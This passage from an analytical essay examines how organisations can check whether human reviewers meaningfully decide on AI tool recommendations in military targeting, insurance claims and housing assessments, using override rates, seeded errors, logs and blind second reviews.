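The US military rejected Barakat's claim and never released the results of a second review. A commander during such a raid has good reason to fear reinforcements, and *d* may have seemed high. But detecting a vehicle does not reveal who is inside, and faster detection gave the commander another urgent decision to make without knowing that. Shabibi also found no evidence that Maven reduced civilian harm in Somalia, where American forces used it from December 2017. The military keeps secret which strikes Maven assisted, so the figures cannot show whether it increased harm.

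### Control exercised in advance

Defenders of speed can also argue that people can do the careful thinking before the moment of decision. Commanders can study an area for weeks, write rules for it and then act on a recommendation in seconds. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that planning can sometimes provide human control in this way, and Cigna makes a similar argument in defence of its coverage policies. Whether this approach works depends on how much of the decision people can settle beforehand.

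| Recommendation | What people can settle beforehand | What still depends on the case |
|---|---|---|
| Fire at a missile approaching a warship | Where and for how long the system may operate, and what counts as a missile | Whether the object is really a friendly aircraft |
| Deny an insurance claim with no diagnosis code | Which codes the insurer needs | Whether the clinic made a clerical error |
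| Deny a blood test as unnecessary | Which diagnoses normally justify it | Why this patient's doctor ordered it |
| Refuse a homeless applicant | How the law treats particular illnesses | How this person copes, and with whose help |
| Bomb a suspected fighter's home | Which roles make a person a lawful target | Whether he has such a role, and who else is in the house |

For the warship, people can exercise most of their control through rules set in advance, provided that the rules limit the operation tightly enough for conditions to stay as the planners expected. This is why the ICRC's condition for autonomous weapons depends on limits on duration, scope and scale. Permission to fire for a month over a busy strait leaves far more to judge later than permission to fire for one hour over empty sea. The Patriot system's attacks on friendly aircraft show how badly even missile defence can go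 wrong.

Cigna's list covers both insurance rows. If fifty claims lack the same code, a doctor can reasonably make one decision for all of them, but the blood test needed a decision of its own. Nick van Terheyden's doctor suspected a vitamin D deficiency and ordered a $350 test, which confirmed it. Cigna refused to pay, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no previous deficiency, though documenting one would have required a test. Seven months after the test, an independent reviewer found that it had been necessary. Anyone could have seen the problem by reading the file with some care, which takes longer than 1.2 seconds.

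People who write rules in advance also need a way to learn when those rules produce wrong decisions. Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal. At that rate, if one in ten of the 300,000 denials was wrong and patients with wrong denials appealed no more often than the rest, the company would have heard about 1,500 of its 30,000 mistakes. Feedback is worse in targeting, because people who are killed cannot appeal and an army may never learn who they were.

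Advance control can therefore replace review of each recommendation when the facts that vary between cases rarely change the answer, limits on use keep it that way, and someone will discover errors soon enough to correct the rule. The bombing of a home meets none of these conditions. Planners can decide that a certain rank makes someone a lawful target, but they cannot establish in advance whether this man holds it or whether his children are in the house. A council likewise cannot establish in advance how a particular applicant copes. But it could adopt a rule accepting everyone with certain severe illnesses, so that its officers have more time for the other applicants.

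### What happens to the case after a refusal

Where somebody does have to review each case, the process must provide a next step after a refusal. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (Wei and Shu, 2026) is mainly about the risk that companies supplying AI models could restrict how armies use them, but several of its design requirements also apply to reviewers. A system's output should not be able to trigger an attack by itself. Staff should be able to reject the output without breaking the workflow, and doubtful or high-stakes cases should go to a higher level of review automatically. The paper makes a conceptual argument and does not test a system built this way.

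The first requirement is that, by default, a recommendation has no effect until someone has reviewed it. Under the time-limited veto on Sharkey's scale, by contrast, it takes effect unless the reviewer objects in time. For most proposed attacks, this default means holding fire. A homeless applicant would get a holding decision, such as a temporary room, until an officer has read the file. The Housing Act already requires temporary accommodation for many applicants during inquiries.

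Such a default costs money, but it makes the shortage of reviewers visible. If one officer reads 52 of 210 files a day, 158 more people are waiting each evening, and by Friday evening there are 790. The council then has to hire staff, simplify its rules or admit that it isn't reviewing these decisions. When unread recommendations take effect automatically, the same shortage produces no queue, and the applicants suffer the consequences of the mistakes.

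A second opinion needs staff as well. Suppose the council hires enough officers to read all 210 files, and they refer one in ten to a senior colleague who spends 20 minutes on each. Those 21 referrals fill the colleague's 420-minute day. If the officers have doubts about twice as many files, half the referrals wait until the next day, and officers will soon learn not to refer their doubts. The recommendation also has to stay on hold while the colleague considers it, or the second opinion will arrive after the letter has gone.

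Officers also have to be able to decide without the tool. Wei and Shu want military systems to have a fallback for when a model is unavailable, but if the fallback is human judgement, it depends on the skill of the people who exercise it. Suppose an officer who was right in 80% of cases before the council bought the tool is right in only 65% after years of approving its answers. When the tool is unavailable, the officer will make 35 mistakes in 100 cases instead of 20. Even when the tool is working, the lost skill matters if the two disagree. By the formula in the previous section, if the tool is right 90% of the time, the chance that the officer is right in a disagreement falls from 0.31 to 0.17. The officer then has good reason to defer, and so gets even less practice.

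These figures are invented, and the managers of a real office would have to measure the loss there. Regular practice without the tool would measure it and help to prevent it. Ten files a week would take 80 of an officer's 2,100 working minutes, less than 4%, plus an experienced colleague's time to review the answers. Some of the files should need a fresh assessment, since a refusal leads to one. A military unit could run the same exercise with its targeting software switched off. If the officers do badly, the council will find out before a morning when the tool is down and 210 people are waiting for an answer.

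## How to tell whether an approval was a human decision

An AI tool gives two housing officers the same recommendation, "not vulnerable". One officer reads the file, interviews the applicant and agrees, while the other approves the recommendation while on the phone to a friend. For both approvals, the council records only an officer's name, a date and an answer that matches the tool's.

The officers differ in what they would have done if the recommendation had been wrong or the case had differed in a way that matters. Suppose the applicant had spent last month in a psychiatric ward and the tool had still recommended "not vulnerable". The first officer would probably have accepted him, while the second would still have refused him. This is a counterfactual test of one reviewer, and the tracking condition applies the same test to a whole system.

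Whether the tool influenced the officer is a separate matter. An officer can learn something from a tool and still be ready to reject its answer when the file contradicts it. Another officer might refuse every applicant, ignoring both the tool's recommendation and the applicants' circumstances.

The test is fair only for differences the officer could have discovered. If nothing in the file or the interview could have revealed a mistake, a careful officer would have missed it too. The test also covers only the officer's answer, so an officer whose manager reverses every override can pass it and still have no power over the letter that goes out.

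### Apparent and actual involvement

In *Strange Loops*, Brennan-Marquez, Levy and Susser (2019) distinguish between whether a person is involved in a decision and whether a person appears to be. By involvement they mean meaningful influence over the particular case, so designing the software does not count. These two questions give four combinations, shown here with examples from the housing office.

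| | Someone has meaningful influence | Nobody has meaningful influence |
|---|---|---|
| A person appears to be involved | "Manifest humanity": an officer reads the file and decides | "Skeuomorphic humanity": an officer approves whatever the tool recommends |
| Nobody appears to be involved | "Faux automation": the council advertises an automatic service, but an officer decides behind the scenes | "Full automation": the tool decides and the council tells applicants so |

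A skeuomorph is a design feature that imitates an older one but no longer serves its function, such as the shutter click on a phone camera. Brennan-Marquez and colleagues apply the idea to people. Their example is a clerk at an American vehicle licensing office who rejects a digital insurance card because the rules require a paper one. The clerk's presence suggests that a good argument might work, but the clerk has no authority to make an exception.

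That clerk can admit to having no choice, but a housing officer who approves everything unread has the authority to accept an applicant and could truthfully say so, which makes the mismatch harder to discover. The definition in *Strange Loops* requires that a person "exercises" influence, so authority an officer never uses does not seem to be enough.

This harms the applicant, who may use her one interview to try to persuade somebody whose answer will not depend on what she says. Brennan-Marquez and colleagues add that the public may choose the wrong remedy. If voters believe that officers make the refusals, they may demand better training for officers when the mistakes come from the tool.

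Organisations' own descriptions are a poor guide to which combination they have. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft impact assessment, cites a survey of organisations that use AI, in which 84% said they checked its outputs and only 2% reported no oversight. But many employers in the ICO's recruitment inquiry had not realised that they were making solely automated decisions.

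### Why override rates mislead

A manager who wants stronger evidence than the officers' own word will probably look first at how often they override the tool. Suppose officers A and B each handle 1,000 cases, 100 of which the tool gets wrong. A reads the files, while B overrides 78 recommendations at random.

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Overrides | 78 | 78 |
| Agreement with the tool | 92.2% | 92.2% |
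| Tool's mistakes caught, out of 100 | 60 | about 8 |
| Correct recommendations overturned, out of 900 | 18 | about 70 |
| Wrong decisions issued | 58 | about 162 |

A and B have the same override rate, but A removes 42 of the wrong decisions the tool would have produced alone, while B adds about 62 wrong decisions.

The correction rate limits how many of the tool's mistakes an officer can have caught, so a rate as low as the one in the Polish job centres is informative if the tool's error rate is known. But a high correction rate doesn't guarantee good oversight. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) warns against assuming that it does and recommends reviewing individual cases as well. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens treats the rate as a starting point for further investigation.

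Changes in the override rate can reveal more than its level. If a faulty update doubled the tool's mistakes to 200 in 1,000, and A still caught 60% of them and wrongly overturned 2% of the correct recommendations, A's overrides would rise from 78 to 136, while B's would stay at 78. A flat rate after a known fault is a bad sign. However, A might not keep catching 60%, since most physicians in the heart-sound trial did not notice that the AI had become less reliable.

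### Planting mistakes on purpose

A council can test its reviewers more directly with seeded errors, which are recommendations it knows to be wrong and places among real ones. Out of 50 seeded errors, A should catch about 30 and B about 4. A would rarely catch fewer than 20, or B more than 10. Telling apart reviewers who are closer in ability takes more seeded errors, because a reviewer who catches 45% of mistakes would match or beat A on a test of 50 about 8% of the time.

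Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, propose a measure of this kind for companies that delegate AI research to AI agents. For decisions reserved for people, such as whether to deploy a new model, a company would report the share of deliberately flawed proposals that its staff override. They argue that "formal human authorization may not guarantee a human decision", and cite a trial in which, 86% of the time, people chose the option their AI agent favoured. They know of no published test of this kind on the people who review AI agents' work at these companies.

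Other industries already run such tests. Pistillo and colleagues point out that American airport security inserts images of fictitious weapons into screeners' live X-ray feeds, and that clinical laboratories must process samples whose results only the examiner knows.

The proposed measure counts only wrong recommendations, so a reviewer who rejected everything would get a perfect score. It should also count the share of correct recommendations that the reviewer overrides. Reviewer A overrides 60% of wrong recommendations and 2% of correct ones, a difference of 58 percentage points. The difference is zero for Reviewer B, and for anyone who approves or rejects everything. These reviewers' decisions do not depend on whether the recommendation is correct, which is what the counterfactual test is meant to detect.

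The choice of seeds matters just as much. Suppose A catches 90% of obvious mistakes, such as a man of 85 recorded as 35, and 30% of subtle ones, and that half the tool's real mistakes are obvious and half are subtle. A would catch 60% of the real mistakes, but 90% of the seeds (45 of 50) if the council planted only obvious ones.

*Known Good, Known Bad* (2026), a protocol for checking AI judgement in science, has several steps a council could borrow. The tester works out the right answer independently, keeps a verified version and changes one thing in a copy. In the housing office, the tool might recommend "not vulnerable" for two files that are identical except that one includes a letter about two recent seizures. If officers refuse both applicants equally often, the letter isn't affecting their decisions. The protocol also calls for quoting the evidence where the answer goes wrong, which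 an officer who overrides the tool at random could seldom do.

Another of its steps is to compare what reviewers catch under ordinary conditions with what they catch when explicitly asked to look for errors. Pistillo and colleagues note that people behave differently when they suspect a test, so results probably overstate what reviewers catch in ordinary work. The comparison helps with this problem and may also suggest why reviewers miss errors. If officers catch 45 of 50 planted errors when told to look but 20 on a normal day, they know enough to do the job and probably lack the time or the motive. If they catch 20 either way, they are more likely to need better information or training.

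Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens suggests regularly testing reviewers with misleading data or outputs, which it calls "mystery-shopping". Where an algorithm selects people for investigation, it also suggests adding some randomly chosen people whom the algorithm did not select, so that reviewers cannot assume the algorithm flagged everyone they review.

### Tests that could hurt someone

If the council planted its 50 errors in live cases and took no other precautions, A would approve about 20 of them and B about 46. The council's test of its staff would then leave some real applicants sleeping outside.

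Invented applicants avoid this, but they take up officers' time. At eight minutes a file, 50 of them would take each officer almost a whole working day, and real applicants would wait longer. An invented applicant also can't come to an interview unless the council hires an actor, and an officer who telephones the invented doctor will discover the test. That call should count as a catch, because the officer has done what the council should want.

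Closed cases are more realistic because they can contain mistakes the tool actually made. But they contain real medical histories, which a colleague may recognise even without the name. If the test shows that an old refusal was wrong, the council should find that applicant and correct the decision.

A third option is to alter the recommendation in a live case and automatically block the letter until somebody restores the right one. The block could fail. Even if it works, the officer has seen a false recommendation that may anchor their judgement, so another officer should decide the case. In a hospital, a nurse who receives a false sepsis alert may draw the patient's blood before anyone can intervene. An army cannot acceptably plant a false target in a live operation, so it must use exercises, which cannot fully reproduce the pressure under which analysts make mistakes.

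Officers deserve to know that the council runs such tests, though not which files are fake. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens warns that monitoring can make reviewers less willing to question an algorithm openly. If a failed test leads straight to a disciplinary hearing, officers may start overriding doubtful cases to protect themselves, or warn one another about suspicious files. A council would learn more by first asking whether the officers who missed the fake files had time to read them.

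The results also give the council a duty to past applicants. B caught 4 of the 50 seeds, so most of the tool's mistakes in B's earlier cases have probably gone uncorrected, and the council should reopen B's refusals.

### Time, logs and written reasons

Most organisations will have to rely on the traces reviewers leave in their ordinary work, because they will have no seeded tests. These traces can often show that a reviewer did not consider a case, but they rarely show that a reviewer did consider it.

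Two seconds is too short to read a forty-page file, but twenty minutes may mean careful reading or a file left open on an unattended screen. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens says there is no ideal review time because it depends on the context. For example, an officer may need only a minute for a file that opens with a letter from a hospice. Averages are especially unreliable, because an officer who averages eight minutes over 52 files may have spent sixteen minutes on half of them and none on the rest.

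A log of opened documents has the same limitation. If an officer never opened the psychiatrist's letter, the letter can't have affected the answer, unless the officer read it on paper or heard about it from a colleague. But an officer who knows that managers count opened documents can click through all of them. An officer who opens every document in the same order, for two seconds each, is probably doing this. It is harder to fake a pattern that varies sensibly with the case, such as going back to a medical letter after an interview that contradicts it.

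Written reasons are better evidence of a human decision when they include details specific to the applicant. One check is to attach an officer's explanation to another applicant's file and see whether a reader notices the mismatch. Few would notice if the explanation were "I have considered all the evidence and agree that the applicant is not significantly more vulnerable", which could describe hundreds of people. An explanation such as "He has had two seizures since he lost his tablets" would be much harder to misplace, and if the tool never had that fact, the officer must have learned it elsewhere. But in a simple case the tool's reasons may be right, and a conscientious officer will have nothing to add.

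Officers can now ask a chatbot to write a specific and plausible explanation from the file, so such an explanation is weaker evidence of a human decision than it used to be. Reasons the officer wrote at the time of the decision are still stronger evidence than reasons written after the applicant has complained, because by then the author knows which points need an answer.

The number of complaints is also easy to misread. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* notes that people may stay silent because they don't know the procedure or fear that complaining will count against them. Few complaints in a month might mean that officers did well, or that the people they refused had no address where they could receive the letter.

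### First answers and blind second reviews

When officers record their own answer before they see the tool's, the council can see how often the tool changed their minds. In the earlier example, the officer is right 80% of the time and the tool 90%, with independent mistakes. They disagree in 260 of 1,000 cases, and the officer is right in 80 of those. An officer who switches to the tool's answer in all 260 has made 1,000 genuine judgements without affecting any result.

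Reviewer A's figures would fit an officer who keeps their own answer in 60 of the 80 cases where the officer is right and in 18 of the 180 where the tool is right. The record is therefore useful only if somebody later establishes whether the officer or the tool was right. Officers can also spoil the record by entering a quick guess that they expect to change, or by learning to predict the tool and entering its likely answer, which would remove the disagreements from the record.

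*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends auditing a sample of agreements for rubber-stamping. The best method is a blind review, in which a second person decides the case without seeing the recommendation or the first officer's answer. But a council would struggle to tell its best officer from its worst this way. Of A's 922 agreements with the tool, 40 (about 4%) are wrong, compared with about 10% of B's. If the second reviewer is also right only 80% of the time and makes independent mistakes, that reviewer will disagree with about 23% of A's agreements and 26% of B's.

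Checking the officers' overrides is more informative. A careful assessor would confirm 60 of A's 78 overrides but only about 8 of B's. Even the second reviewer who is right 80% of the time would agree with about 66% of A's and 26% of B's. An officer who never overrides anything has no overrides to check, so the council needs to use seeded errors for that officer.

Blind review can also penalise the overrides that matter most. Suppose the first officer accepts the man with epilepsy because of what he said about his tablets at the interview. A second reviewer who sees only the doctor's letter will refuse him and record the override as a mistake. The second reviewer needs to speak to the applicant, or at least read interview notes that leave out the first officer's conclusion. Two officers who learned the same mistake about the law will agree with each other, so some second reviewers should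 come from outside the office.

### One decision or a whole practice

Seeded errors and override figures show how a reviewer usually handles cases, but an applicant wants to know what happened in hers. A reviewer who is usually careful may approve a file unread at the end of a bad day, and one who is usually careless may recognise an applicant's street, become curious and read every page.

B read one applicant's file carefully and neglected the others, but it would be odd to tell that applicant that she had no human decision because of how B treated everybody else. So rubber-stamping seems to be a property of the individual decision, and a reviewer's usual practice is evidence about it. But the counterfactual test cannot examine a decision entirely on its own. To find out whether an officer would have noticed a hospital admission, we have to suppose that the officer works through the changed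 file in the same way as the real one. On Fischer's account of responsibility, we similarly hold the person's "mechanism" fixed while the reasons change. For B's one careful decision, we should hold the careful reading fixed rather than B's general habit.

An average across all of a reviewer's decisions can hide the ones that had no real review, as in an example from the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*. Software marks job candidates red, amber or green, and the manager has been trained to review them all. The manager looks closely at the greens, reviews some of the ambers and only glances at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO concludes that the red rejections were rubber-stamped and are therefore solely automated, even though other candidates in the same process had a real review.

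If the manager read 50 green files for ten minutes each and gave 450 red ones two seconds each, the average would be just over a minute per candidate, though no candidate got close to that. The council's results would also mislead if it planted only wrong acceptances as tests. Officers may catch nearly all of those, because flats are scarce, while approving wrong refusals without checking them.

### What a court or regulator could prove

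The majority in *Pintarich* held that a decision requires a mental process, but a court can seldom observe one. In a single case, the best evidence that there was none is a log showing that the officer approved within seconds without opening anything. Without such a log, a refused applicant has little evidence, particularly where judges are as reluctant to let anyone question the decision-maker as the US Supreme Court was in the last *Morgan* case.

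Evidence about the officer's practice may help. In the earlier example, an officer had time to read 52 of 210 files a day, so about three in four approvals were given without reading the file. If nothing distinguishes the applicant's file from the others, it is more likely than not that nobody read it. But an applicant whose file the officer did read could bring the same figures to court. Legal philosophers have long disagreed about whether such a statistic alone should be enough to win a civil case. It does seem a good enough reason to require the council to respond with whatever it knows about the particular file.

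The result will therefore often depend on who has the burden of proof. The Amsterdam appeal court expected Uber to show what its staff had contributed, and Lord Sales would expect an official to be able to show meaningful oversight. Under the ICO's draft guidance, organisations should keep a record of how a person was involved. If that record is missing, the case can go against whichever side has the burden of proof, whether that is the council or the applicant.

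A court can also avoid the question of what the officer was thinking by ordering a different officer to take the decision again without seeing the recommendation first. A fresh assessment takes 40 minutes, which is much less time than a hearing about whether the first officer was paying attention eight months ago. However, it doesn't help other people whose files the first officer approved.

Regulators are better placed to help them because they can compare logs across thousands of files or require seeded tests. They can also order a change without proving that any particular approval was not a human decision. An employer that cannot show the ICO that a person was meaningfully involved in every decision can still comply by applying the safeguards for solely automated decisions.

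These rules also affect whether organisations test their reviewers. A council that runs seeded tests creates records that refused applicants may later use against it. If courts and regulators act only on bad results, a cautious legal department may advise the council not to test, so that it has nothing to disclose. That advice makes less sense if the council must prove that its reviewers make a difference, because without a test its only evidence may be their signatures.
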